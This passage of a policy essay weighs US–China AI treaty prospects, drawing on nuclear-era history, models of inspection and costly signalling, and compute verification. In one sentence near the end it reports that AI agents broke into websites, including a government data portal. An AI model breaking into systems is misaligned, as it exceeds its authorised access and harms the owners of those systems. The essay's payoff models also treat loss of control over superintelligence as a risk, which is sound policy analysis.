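An obvious objection for Americans is that China would use a pause to catch up. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the Chinese state is poorly suited to independent audits and to honest disclosure of work linked to its military. In his view, Plan A wrongly assumes that China would be as open to auditors as America is, and that America would have as much command over industry as China has. If he is right about China, it could continue its work in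 secret while American companies slowed down. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the related point that countries are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly increase their power.

MIRI agrees that the objection holds for a pause by one country. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It therefore wants both countries to stop together, with inspectors in each other's data centres, but it lists the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of its proposed agreement.

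The AI Futures Project's bolder answer is that China should catch up. It does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to use it to slow down, and it fears that a single leading company or country could become a dictatorship. That would be harder if several companies in several countries had similar systems. This is a reasonable answer for people who fear concentrated power, but not for an American official who wants America to hold that power. The project itself predicts that the leading companies and much of the US executive branch would oppose full transparency.

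The disagreement depends mostly on how dangerous superintelligence is, which some invented numbers can show. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race. Winning and keeping control of the result is worth 10 to it, a Chinese victory is worth 0, a treaty that holds is worth 6, and a superintelligence that escapes control is worth −100. Let *q* be the chance that whoever builds it first loses control, and *c* the chance that China secretly breaks the treaty and gets there first. Then

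racing is worth 8(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, and

the treaty is worth 6(1 − *c*) − 100*qc*.

If *q* is 10 per cent, racing is worth −2.8, and the treaty is better if the chance of successful Chinese cheating is below 55 per cent. If *q* is 2 per cent, racing is worth 5.84, and the treaty is better only if that chance is below 2 per cent. Two officials who agree about China's intentions and the quality of the inspections could therefore still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about *q*. Better verification would do little to persuade the one who thinks the danger is small.

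## How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

The nuclear episodes of 1944, 1946 and 1949 differed on several points that would matter to an AI treaty, and which one most closely matches AI depends on the point being compared. People who argue over such a treaty often speak of "the nuclear precedent" as if there were only one.

| | Bohr's appeal, 1944 | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Superbomb, 1949–50 | AI treaty, 2026 |
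|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who led | The United States, with Britain as junior partner | The United States, which had the only atomic bombs | The United States in atomic bombs; nobody had a workable superbomb | American companies, with Chinese ones about six months behind by MIRI's estimate |
| Did the thing exist yet? | No, but it was a year away | Yes | No | Powerful AI does, superintelligence does not |
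| Could outsiders see cheating? | Only through spies | Mostly not, since mines and plants were easy to hide | Yes, because a new design needed a huge test explosion | They can see large data centres, but not what the chips are computing |
| Did anyone ask the rival? | No | Yes, in public and on one set of terms | No | The two governments have discussed guardrails, but neither has publicly proposed a ban |
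| What is known of the rival's aims? | Stalin had a small bomb project; his answer is anyone's guess | He wanted his own bomb and would probably have refused | His hydrogen bomb programme dated from 1948; he would probably have refused or cheated | China calls for global governance of AI, but its private terms are unknown |

In all three nuclear episodes, American leaders had to decide before they knew what Stalin would accept, and they worried more about losing their lead than about missing the chance of an agreement. Much the same seems true of American leaders today. An AI treaty resembles the superbomb pledge in its timing, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence that they would have to give up. Inspecting for violations would be closer to what the Baruch Plan required, because forbidden work would take place in the same buildings as permitted work.

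The three nuclear failures in the table are not independent, because they involved the same two governments, and Stalin ruled one of them throughout. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the whole period is to some extent a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how leaders formed their beliefs and made decisions, and putting less weight on outcomes. The warning applies equally to people who cite the failure of 1946 as proof that AI treaties will fail.

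### The transparency–security trade-off

Arms races are expensive, yet governments seldom agree to limit them. Each side may fear that the other will cheat, but governments rarely remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because someone who checks a military base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it.

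In their model, one state could arm and another wants to prevent it. In each period the arming state can keep the agreement or secretly try to arm, which costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If the attempt fails, the inspecting state detects it with probability *τ*, which rises with the amount of inspection. Let *S* be what the agreement saves the two states together, and *G* what the arming state gains from success compared with being punished. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the arming state will keep the agreement if

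[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds or because inspectors catch it, multiplied by the largest reward the inspecting state could offer for compliance. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 60, *k* is 1 and an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. Inspection must catch at least 44 per cent of failed attempts. If technical progress raises the chance of success to 15 per cent, inspection must catch about 76 per cent. If the agreement is more valuable, with *S* at 20, and the chance of success stays at 10 per cent, catching 17 per cent is enough.

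This gives the minimum level of inspection needed. There is also a maximum, because inspectors could learn so much that their government would rather attack, or build weapons to exploit what it had learned, than keep the agreement. An agreement that needs inspectors is possible only if the minimum needed to catch cheating in time is no higher than the maximum the inspected state can safely accept. If that maximum were 60 per cent, the agreement in the example would work when cheating succeeds 10 per cent of the time but fail when it succeeds 15 per cent of the time.

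Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspecting state would learn of any violation at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed.

That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a state wants weapons for the better terms they would bring, so its rival can offer some of those terms in advance. This assumption may not fit Stalin. A ruler who wanted a bomb for its own sake, or for a war he expected in twenty years, might refuse any offer. The trade-off explains why two governments can fail to reach an agreement they would both prefer, but it doesn't show that Stalin wanted one.

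The historical evidence for the trade-off is fairly strong. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspectors because spies could see the ships being built, which took years and usually happened in the open. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks were low and it did not want anyone, least of all its French allies, to see what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

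Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that avoid the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. It later proposed opening a single production facility to inspectors and devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

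### Mines, test explosions and data centres

Coe and Vaynman's article does not cover the Baruch Plan, but the trade-off it describes fits 1946 well. An agreement would have needed very extensive inspection, because one hidden set of plants could have produced a decisive weapon. The Soviet Union could tolerate only limited inspection while the United States had bombs it could drop on Soviet plants.

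The two limits also depended on each other. If the United States had given up its bombs first, a list of Soviet plants would have been less dangerous, and Moscow could have accepted more inspection. But Washington would then have disarmed before inspections began. The staging problem of 1946 came partly from this trade-off. In 1959 the Soviet Union openly described the difficulty at the United Nations. According to Coe and Vaynman, it proposed that inspection become more intrusive as disarmament progressed. The proposal was sensible but came thirteen years late, and it led to no agreement.

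American officials had secrets to protect too. In 1951 the CIA estimated that detailed inspection would greatly help Soviet atomic research, although the United States would learn more overall because Soviet society was so closed. A secret American paper of 1963 concluded that Soviet leaders worried mainly about revealing targets, but also had a "fundamental objection" to any outside authority on Soviet territory. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that protected him because he thought the United States would use what it learned to overthrow him.

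The trade-off arises only when an agreement needs the inspected state's cooperation. The thermonuclear test ban that Fermi and Rabi implied in 1949 would have avoided it, since aircraft could detect a violation from outside Soviet territory. Outsiders would also have had to detect cheating early enough to respond, and York's later estimates of lead times suggest that they probably would have. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests supports the point about cooperation. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, because a small underground explosion could resemble an earthquake and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

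Data centres are harder to monitor than test explosions but easier than Soviet mines. Satellites can find the large ones, but the same chips that train a forbidden system can also serve ordinary customers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of governments that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing the civilian ones. Negotiators between the wars faced this dilemma with aircraft, and the United States ruled out direct limits on military planes because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended.

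Cheating could also be very quick. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions two thresholds common in regulatory proposals: a cluster of chips that performs 10²⁰ operations a second, and a training run of 10²⁵ operations. At full speed, such a cluster would finish such a run in about 28 hours. At a third of full speed, it would take three and a half days. Spies in the 1920s had years to notice a battleship. Inspectors who visited a data centre every few months would arrive far too late, so monitoring would have to be nearly continuous.

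Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom is from the campaign group PauseAI, propose eleven mechanisms that could help with this. They include chips with a built-in cap on computation, chips that run only under licence, a global register of chips, and checks on buyers. A built-in cap would be especially useful because, like the sensor at the missile factory, it could confirm compliance while revealing little else. However, they concede that the mechanisms that require hardware changes are not ready.

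Governments might allow more inspection of data centres than Stalin would have allowed at his mines. Satellites have already revealed where the large data centres are, so inspectors would expose few new targets. Private companies own most American data centres, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be less dangerous at civilian sites in an open society. It would be more dangerous in China, where the state conceals more, and in any data centre that also does military work. The greatest risk in either country is theft of the model weights, since anyone who copied them would have the whole system.

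The proposals of 2025 and 2026 try to close the gap in different ways. MIRI's draft agreement would cap training so low that inspectors would have less to distinguish. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would publish nearly all research in advance, so that foreign auditors would have few secrets left to steal apart from the weights. Both give up something valuable. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers of the 1920s could have made an agreement on land forces easier to verify by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic loss might have been too great. Their model leaves out such costs, which for AI could be the largest of all.

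### What is different about AI

Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between early nuclear technology and AI, and most of them would make an AI treaty harder. Private companies lead AI development. AI is already spread across the economy, and entering the field costs less than it did for the atomic bomb. Its dangers are harder to picture, and accidents may be harder to prevent because AI systems are complex and adaptive. The value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after a surprise attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would stop bringing an advantage. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* similarly calls AI's strategic value "continuous, not binary". A treaty could therefore set its limit at almost any level of ability, and a country that stopped there would have no natural reason to feel safe.

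Corporate ownership limits how far the nuclear cases apply to AI. In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the plants that made them, so a treaty binding the government would have covered the technology. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, points out that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models in a Stanford index. An AI treaty would require the American and Chinese governments first to control their own companies and then to convince each other that they had done so.

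A few of the differences favor a treaty. The great powers know much more about each other than they did in 1946. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that great-power relations were less zero-sum than US-Soviet relations had been, but American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China have since made that judgment less secure.

They also note that the world had seen Hiroshima, whereas with AI there may be no such warning before governments have to act. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, thinks it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They didn't set up the International Atomic Energy Agency until 1957, more than a decade later. Stalin responded to Hiroshima by accelerating his own bomb programme, so a visible AI disaster might just as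 easily speed up a race as stop one.

Röhrlich also disputes the common claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, had a clear line between safe and dangerous uses. She writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where that line was. Governments settled the question through negotiation and adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. If she is right, the lack of a clear line is a weaker objection to an AI treaty than critics suppose.

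In her review of 43 works, Hatz argues that differences like these do not make the comparison useless. Scholars use it in three ways, none of which requires AI to be much like a bomb. They borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence. They also draw warnings from it. Toby Ord, for example, found that Soviet spies penetrated even the wartime bomb project, and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope of keeping a secret lead. Finally, they use it to show that governments once took radical ideas seriously, as Emery-Xu and colleagues do with the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

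That is a good defence of most of the literature, though Hatz included only works that set out to learn from nuclear history, and people who think that history has nothing to teach would seldom write such works. The defence does not apply to the argument that early control was possible in the 1940s and is therefore possible for AI. That argument holds only if the claim about the past is true and the two cases are alike in the ways that made control possible. The defence does apply to a more modest use of the same history, as a warning that governments can let years pass without asking each other what they would accept.

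Whether a nuclear-style system would suit AI depends on how the technology develops. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer concludes that a broad international system might suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical equipment that governments can monitor. Advanced AI probably meets the last two conditions now. If it became cheap while remaining dangerous, Vermeer thinks the rules for genetic engineering would be a better model.

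### Whether rivals must first be vulnerable to each other

Another RAND study, by Boudreaux and colleagues, leads to a more pessimistic view of early treaties. They trace the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the superpowers' vulnerability to each other and, as Hatz reports, think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" would mean and how each would benefit from restraint. If they are right, rivals would agree to limit superintelligence only after each could threaten the other with it, which would be too late for a preventive treaty.

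But mutual vulnerability does not seem to have been enough. In 1964 the two superpowers could already destroy each other's cities, yet their talks on freezing missile numbers failed. The similar SALT talks succeeded a few years later, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. This kind of vulnerability was not always necessary either, since the naval powers limited their battleships long before anyone had nuclear weapons. Monitoring explains more of these cases, and governments could develop it for AI without waiting for superintelligence. They would not have to wait for friendlier relations either, since a survey of past agreements in War on the Rocks found that arms control is possible both when relations are tense and when they are better.

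The United States and China are also vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities, will not change this. If he is right, a country that kept an AI treaty while its rival cheated would still have its nuclear deterrent, much as York thought American atomic bombs would have protected the United States in the 1950s. That deterrent would offer less protection if superintelligence could find hidden submarines or disable missiles, as some people expect.

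Another contributor to the collection, Sarah Kreps, argues that the greatest risk comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows what it can do and governments may miscalculate, so faster development could be stabilising. Teller made a similar argument for continuing hydrogen bomb research in 1945. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, argues, however, that haste is already making developers cut corners. The strength of Kreps's case depends on whether governments could still control the technology once they understood it, as they could with hydrogen bombs.

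### When a small chance of success is enough

An advocate can concede nearly all of this and reply that the stakes are so high that even a small chance of a treaty justifies trying for one. Comparing the gain from an agreement with the effort of asking for it supports this reply, but leaves out the harm that negotiations can do. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from the nuclear case that attempts at cooperation risk strategic, diplomatic, political and technological losses.

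Let *p* be the chance that talks produce a treaty, and *C* the cost if they fail. If they succeed, let *h* be the chance that the rival secretly breaks the treaty, *V* the gain from a treaty that holds, and *D* the harm from relying on one that does not. Trying is worthwhile if

*p*[(1 − *h*)*V* − *hD*] > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Provided the expression in square brackets is positive, this means that *p* must be greater than

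*C* / [*C* + (1 − *h*)*V* − *hD*].

Suppose *V* and *D* are both 100. Quiet talks that reveal a little about American capabilities might mean a loss of 1 if they fail. Halting AI development during the talks, without waiting for the rival to do the same, might mean a loss of 20. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the kind of attempt.

| | 20% chance of secret cheating | 40% chance of secret cheating |
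|---|---|---|
| Quiet talks | Worthwhile if success is at least 1.6% likely | At least 4.8% |
| A halt during talks | At least 25% | At least 50% |

If the chance of secret cheating reaches 50 per cent, no chance of success is high enough, because the treaty would be worth nothing on average. Raising the stakes does not change this if *V* and *D* rise together. Stressing how terrible superintelligence would be therefore does not by itself answer a critic who doubts that inspectors could catch a violation. The best answer is that *D* is small. Someone who expects the race itself to end in catastrophe would set *D* near zero, since a broken treaty could hardly make matters worse.

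The nuclear episodes give little help in estimating *p*, because one ruler's probable refusals in the 1940s do not show whether another government's chance of accepting an AI treaty is 2 per cent or 20. Quiet talks would be worth trying almost anywhere in that range if verification were reasonably good, so the uncertainty matters mainly for a halt, which would need a chance of success that nothing in the 1940s supports. Trying Bohr's proposal of 1944 or talks on the superbomb in early 1950 would have required little sacrifice, but accepting the Gromyko Plan would have required an extremely large one from the United States.

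### The closing window as an argument for war

In the 1940s, some people who believed time was running out favored force instead of a treaty. The American generals who wanted to use force against the Soviet Union reasoned from the same facts as the scientists: the American monopoly would end, a hostile state would then have the bomb, and nothing could be done after that. Leslie Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy an untrustworthy country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat.

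Some people held both views at once. Between 1945 and 1948 Bertrand Russell, who read out the scientists' statement of 1955, repeatedly argued that while the United States still had the only atomic bombs, it should threaten the Soviet Union with war if necessary to make it accept international control. He wanted much the same institution as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed, but he gave the deadline more weight than the report did and drew a harsher conclusion from it.

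In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that expects its rival to become stronger can offer an agreement, build up its own weapons, attack, or accept the change. The larger the expected change, the more the state gains by preventing it, whether by agreement or by force. An expected shift in power is therefore a reason to act soon, but advocates of early AI treaties need a separate argument for choosing a treaty over the other options.

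The US nuclear monopoly ended in August 1949 without a treaty or a preventive war, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. That counts against Groves and Russell, who thought the end of the monopoly was too dangerous to accept, although luck may have helped prevent nuclear war in the crises that followed. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because deterrence relies on a government's desire to survive and might not restrain a machine.

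Some proposals for controlling AI already involve force. MIRI's draft agreement allows military strikes on forbidden projects as a last resort. Hatz describes a proposal for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals would deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure it needs. Its supporters hope the threat would be enough, but a government that believed its rival was months from superintelligence might carry out the threat, just as some American officers wanted to strike before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

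Failed negotiations could make such an attack more likely. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors to protect the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and Coe and Vaynman believe this contributed to the 2003 war. China might likewise refuse to open its data centres because of the other secrets inside them, and Americans might take the refusal as proof of a secret project.

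Even a small risk of this kind can greatly raise the chance of success that quiet talks need to be worthwhile. Suppose a war would be a loss of 1,000, and failed talks made it one percentage point more likely. The expected loss from failure would rise by 10. With a 20 per cent chance of secret cheating, the talks would then need about a 15 per cent chance of success, rather than 1.6 per cent. Negotiators can reduce the danger by asking only for inspections that the other side could safely accept, because refusing more intrusive ones would reveal very little about its intentions.

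## Signals that a rival is open to a deal

Asking a rival what it would accept is useful only if the government can judge how credible the answer is. A rival may send polite delegations and promise to cooperate whether it wants an agreement or only wants its competitor to slow down. The government therefore has to look for actions that a rival would avoid if it didn't want an agreement.

### Why words reveal little

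In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis separated signals, whose meaning depends on convention, from indices, which observers believe reflect what a government really can or will do. Any government can call for peace, whatever it intends. Moving tanks away from a border is closer to an index, because a government that planned to attack would need them there. Indices can also mislead, because a government that knows what its rival is watching can stage it. Later writers tend to call both signals and ask what the sender gives up or risks by sending them.

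James Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), asked why governments fight wars when a settlement would spare both sides the losses. Part of his answer is that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and can gain by exaggerating both. Announcing the truth does not help, because a bluffing government would make the same announcement. The same reasoning applies to friendly words, because a government that plans to cheat on an agreement has every reason to sound as sincere as one that plans to keep it.

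Statements that require no sacrifice can still be useful when neither side gains by lying. Two governments that both want to avoid an accidental war can usually believe each other when one says a missile launch is only a test.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon described two ways to make a message costly. A leader can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish him for breaking. These methods suit threats better than reassurance, because mobilising troops also protects the country, while a concession made to show goodwill usually leaves it more exposed. A government that sincerely wants a deal may therefore do nothing, which makes it hard to distinguish from one that doesn't want a deal.

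Andrew Kydd worked out when reassurance is possible, most fully in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his model, trustworthy states can prove themselves if they are willing to run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. The signal has to be risky enough to deter an untrustworthy state from sending it, but not so risky that a trustworthy state won't send it either.

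A simplified version shows what this requires. Let *r* be the chance that a rival responds to a signal by cooperating. A willing state gains *W* from that cooperation and loses *a* by sending the signal. An unwilling state gains *U* by exploiting the rival's trust and loses *b* by sending the signal. Only the willing state will send it if

*a* < *rW* and *b* > *rU*.

Suppose *r* is one half, *W* is 10 and *U* is 4. The willing state will accept any loss below 5, and the unwilling state any loss below 2. Both will make a speech, because it involves no loss. Only the willing state will make a concession that involves a loss of 3, so that concession distinguishes it from the unwilling one. Neither will make a concession that involves a loss of 8.

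If an unwilling state could gain 50 by exploiting its rival's trust, it would accept a loss of up to 25, so no concession that hurt willing and unwilling states equally could show which was which. Superintelligence may create this situation, since a country that kept working while its rival stopped might gain a decisive lead. Inspection could still work, because the harm it does depends on what the inspected state has to hide. An honest state might lose 3 in exposed secrets, while a cheat could expect to lose 30 when inspectors found the forbidden project. A large sacrifice alone may not be enough, so the best signals for AI are probably acts that hurt a cheat more than an honest state.

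Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for it, although laboratory players risk far less than governments do. Real audiences may also be harder to reassure than the model assumes. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, Kim (2022) found that people took another state's aggressive acts as proof of deep hostility but doubted its cooperative ones. If officials share this bias, a rival may have to send several good signals to make up for one bad one.

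### How far a signal should change an estimate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials see a 20 per cent chance that China would accept a workable AI treaty. China then makes a friendly statement about AI safety. If 90 per cent of willing governments and 80 per cent of unwilling ones would make such a statement, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22 per cent.

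Suppose that China instead accepts foreign inspectors in its data centres, which 50 per cent of willing governments and 5 per cent of unwilling ones would do. The new estimate is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 71 per cent.

A government's statement that it is open to a deal is weaker evidence of willingness than its acceptance of inspectors. A willing government is more likely to make the statement than to accept inspectors, but unwilling governments make it nearly as often as willing ones. Repeating the statement adds even less evidence, because the government probably still has whatever reason it had for making it the first time, sincere or not.

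If a rival refuses inspectors, the estimated chance that it is open to a deal should fall from 20 per cent to about 12, though the size of the drop depends on how often willing governments also refuse. Suppose inspections frighten nearly everyone, and only 10 per cent of willing governments and 1 per cent of unwilling ones would accept them. An acceptance then still raises the estimate to 71 per cent, but a refusal lowers it only to about 18.5 per cent. So a government can learn a lot from asking for something difficult, provided it does not treat a refusal as proof of bad faith.

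### The signals of 1945 and 1946

The Soviet Union's agreement in December 1945 to create the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) was weak evidence that it would accept international control of atomic energy. The commission could only make proposals, and the Soviet Union had kept its veto on security matters. Even a Soviet government determined to reject control would have wanted a seat, because staying out would have let the Americans write the plan alone. If 95 per cent of willing governments and 85 per cent of unwilling ones would have joined, an American who had put the chance of Soviet willingness at 20 per cent should have raised it only to 22 per cent. Accepting the principle of stages also committed the Soviet Union to little, since nobody had yet said what the stages were, and nothing in the agreement required Stalin to slow his bomb programme.

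Molotov's conciliatory arrival in New York in the autumn of 1946 deserves even less weight. A foreign minister can easily be polite without wanting a deal, and before the end of October he was attacking the American plan in the General Assembly. In the same speech, as Holloway recalls in his article for the Wilson Center, he warned that one side might answer the other's atomic bombs with its own, "and perhaps something else".

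Molotov's statement of 4 December, that the veto would not apply to inspection, was better evidence. He made it before governments that would remember it, so it committed him to some extent. But he left the promise so vague that Vyshinsky could narrow it four days later without openly breaking it, and the Soviet Union suffered almost no consequences. Historians can now read the cables behind these offers, but Holloway cautions that the care Stalin and Molotov took over the offers does not mean they thought an agreement possible or desirable.

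Soviet officials had to interpret American signals too. The United States kept making atomic bombs during the talks, and in July 1946, within six weeks of Baruch's speech, it exploded two at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It invited observers from the UNAEC countries, including the Soviet Union. Soviet officials could have taken the invitation as a sign of openness or as a threat.

American bomb production was weak evidence of bad faith, though it looked bad, because even a sincere government would probably have kept making bombs until the process ended. Suppose that 80 per cent of willing governments and 95 per cent of unwilling ones would have continued production. A Soviet official who put the chance of American sincerity at 20 per cent should then have lowered it only to about 17 per cent when production continued, but raised it to 50 per cent if production had stopped. The Soviets could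 not have seen a halt from outside, however, so Washington would have had to let them into its plants, and the Atomic Energy Act was an obstacle to that from that summer on.

Neither the American nor the Soviet government did anything that would have been both useful to the other and hard to fake. The Americans could have let Soviet engineers confirm that one plant had stopped work, or the Soviets could have shown foreigners one uranium mine. Either step would have exposed only a small part of that country's nuclear programme.

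### Gorbachev's troop cuts

A much better signal came in December 1988, when Mikhail Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. He asked for nothing in return. A Soviet leader who planned to attack Western Europe, or to keep Eastern Europe's communist governments in power by force, would have needed those divisions, and other countries could see whether they left.

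The signal proved reliable. Withdrawals began in 1989, and when the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell that autumn, Gorbachev did not send troops to save them. Kydd uses Gorbachev's policies as his main example of successful reassurance.

Even the Soviet troop cuts could be explained another way, because the Soviet economy was struggling and a hostile government short of money might have cut its army too. But the choice of which forces to cut was more informative than the number, since a government that only wanted to save money could have disbanded units deep inside the Soviet Union instead of starting with the tanks nearest to West Germany. The United States was slow to respond, and President George H. W. Bush's administration spent its first months in 1989 reviewing policy.

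Gorbachev could also take the risk more safely than Stalin could have in 1946. The Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons, so a weaker army in Germany did not expose it to conquest.

### Signals for an AI treaty

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied the theory to AI in a report called *Decoding Intentions*. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down or breaks its promise. It uses the same four categories as Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*:

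- A government ties its hands when it makes a public commitment, for example by voting in an international body or promising to test AI models.
- It sinks costs when it pays at the start, as with licensing rules or expensive facilities for testing.
- It pays in instalments when it accepts a continuing burden, such as verification or an accounting of the chips in its data centres.
- It takes on reducible costs when it pays first but can recover some of the money later, for example by investing in AI models that people can interpret more easily.

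CSET was mainly interested in preventing misunderstanding and accidental escalation, and some of its examples would be poor evidence that a government wants to limit superintelligence. A government racing to build superintelligence would also want good testing facilities, for example. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests a useful further test, fakeability, which is how easy it is to send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to show. Five possible signals look promising for a treaty, though all of them can be faked to some degree.

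Accepting inspection of data centres is probably the most informative signal, since a cheating state has more to lose from it than an honest one. A government could still fake openness by letting inspectors into harmless sites and doing the forbidden work elsewhere. It could also insist on weeks of notice, or show inspectors the buildings but not the records of what the chips had computed. Inspectors would learn much more if they could choose the site and arrive the next day.

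A government could also declare its compute by telling a rival how many advanced chips it has and where they are. The obvious way to cheat is to leave some out, and a small omission might be enough. If a country had a million chips, each as fast as an NVIDIA H100, and declared 900,000, the hidden 100,000 running at full speed could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in little more than a day. But the rival could check the declaration against chip sales, satellite pictures and electricity use, and one discovered omission would discredit the rest. Chips made at home or smuggled in would be the hardest to check.

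Halting a training run sacrifices time and money, but outsiders may not know what the developer gave up. The run may have been failing anyway, or the developer may resume it from a saved copy in another building. The Soviet Union had a similar problem when it stopped testing nuclear weapons from August 1985 to February 1987. American officials dismissed the halt as propaganda, partly because the Soviets had just finished a series of tests. A halt would be more convincing if it came at an inconvenient moment and outsiders could confirm that the chips were idle. The loss also depends on who is ahead. If Chinese companies are six months behind, a three-month American halt would halve the lead, while a three-month Chinese halt would extend it to nine months.

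Giving negotiators real authority is a weaker signal because it is easier to fake. A government can send a famous minister with secret instructions to concede nothing. A better test is whether negotiators can answer a specific question, trade one term for another and still stand by their statements a week later. The Soviet delegation of December 1946 did badly by that standard. For the United States, authority also has to include some plan for winning approval in Congress, since a president cannot ratify a treaty alone.

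A country would send a strong signal by proposing terms that bind itself first, if the first step involved a real loss. The usual way to fake this signal is to offer up something the country does not have or no longer needs. A country with few advanced chips could propose a ban on the largest data centres, and a country with the best models could propose freezing everyone's AI abilities at today's level. Both would be asking the rival to give up more. Neither the American nor the Soviet plan of 1946 met this standard, since each required the other side to give something up first.

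Private companies complicate all five signals. A company may halt a training run because of a lawsuit or a safety failure, even if its government doesn't want a treaty. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot said it would publish the weights of Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. Publishing the weights would show foreigners what the model can do, but a company may do this just to win users, and nobody can recall or monitor the copies. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* suggests that a signal can be powerful when governments and companies send it together. For example, a government might endorse a company's halt and invite the rival to verify it.

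### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The US and Chinese governments have talked a good deal about AI in 2026, and Trump and Xi had met three times by late November. But neither government has publicly sent any of the stronger signals.

| Signal | United States, to late November 2026 | China, to late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centres | No public offer | No public offer |
| Declaring compute | No public offer to China; tighter controls on China's access to American chips | No public offer; building its own chips |
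| Halting a training run | No government halt; Trump opposes rules that would "stifle" the technology | No government halt; Xi calls for AI to stay under human control |
| Giving negotiators authority | The Treasury secretary speaks publicly for the talks, but no mandate to trade limits is known | Xi has backed the talks in person, but no mandate to trade limits is known |
| Binding itself first | No offer | No offer, although China has founded an international AI organisation |

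The most concrete result came on 25 September, when the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the two countries are discussing a limit on superintelligence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The Chinese one calls it an "AI Dialogue", even though the White House said that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term.

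The dialogue is weak evidence by the test of costly signals, because a government would also join if it only wanted to slow its rival or learn what the rival was building. The incident channel is more useful, but it is little evidence of openness to a treaty, because even governments determined to race want to avoid a war started by a malfunction. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis and kept building missiles.

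Once in use, the channel could still produce signals that are credible because they hurt the sender. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions that OpenAI's agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If an American system broke into a Chinese network, promptly admitting it would embarrass Washington and reveal something about American systems. A government that wanted the channel only to question its rival would avoid such admissions. But the announcements don't define "incident". Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether the term covers a stolen model or a market crash, and who will answer at each end.

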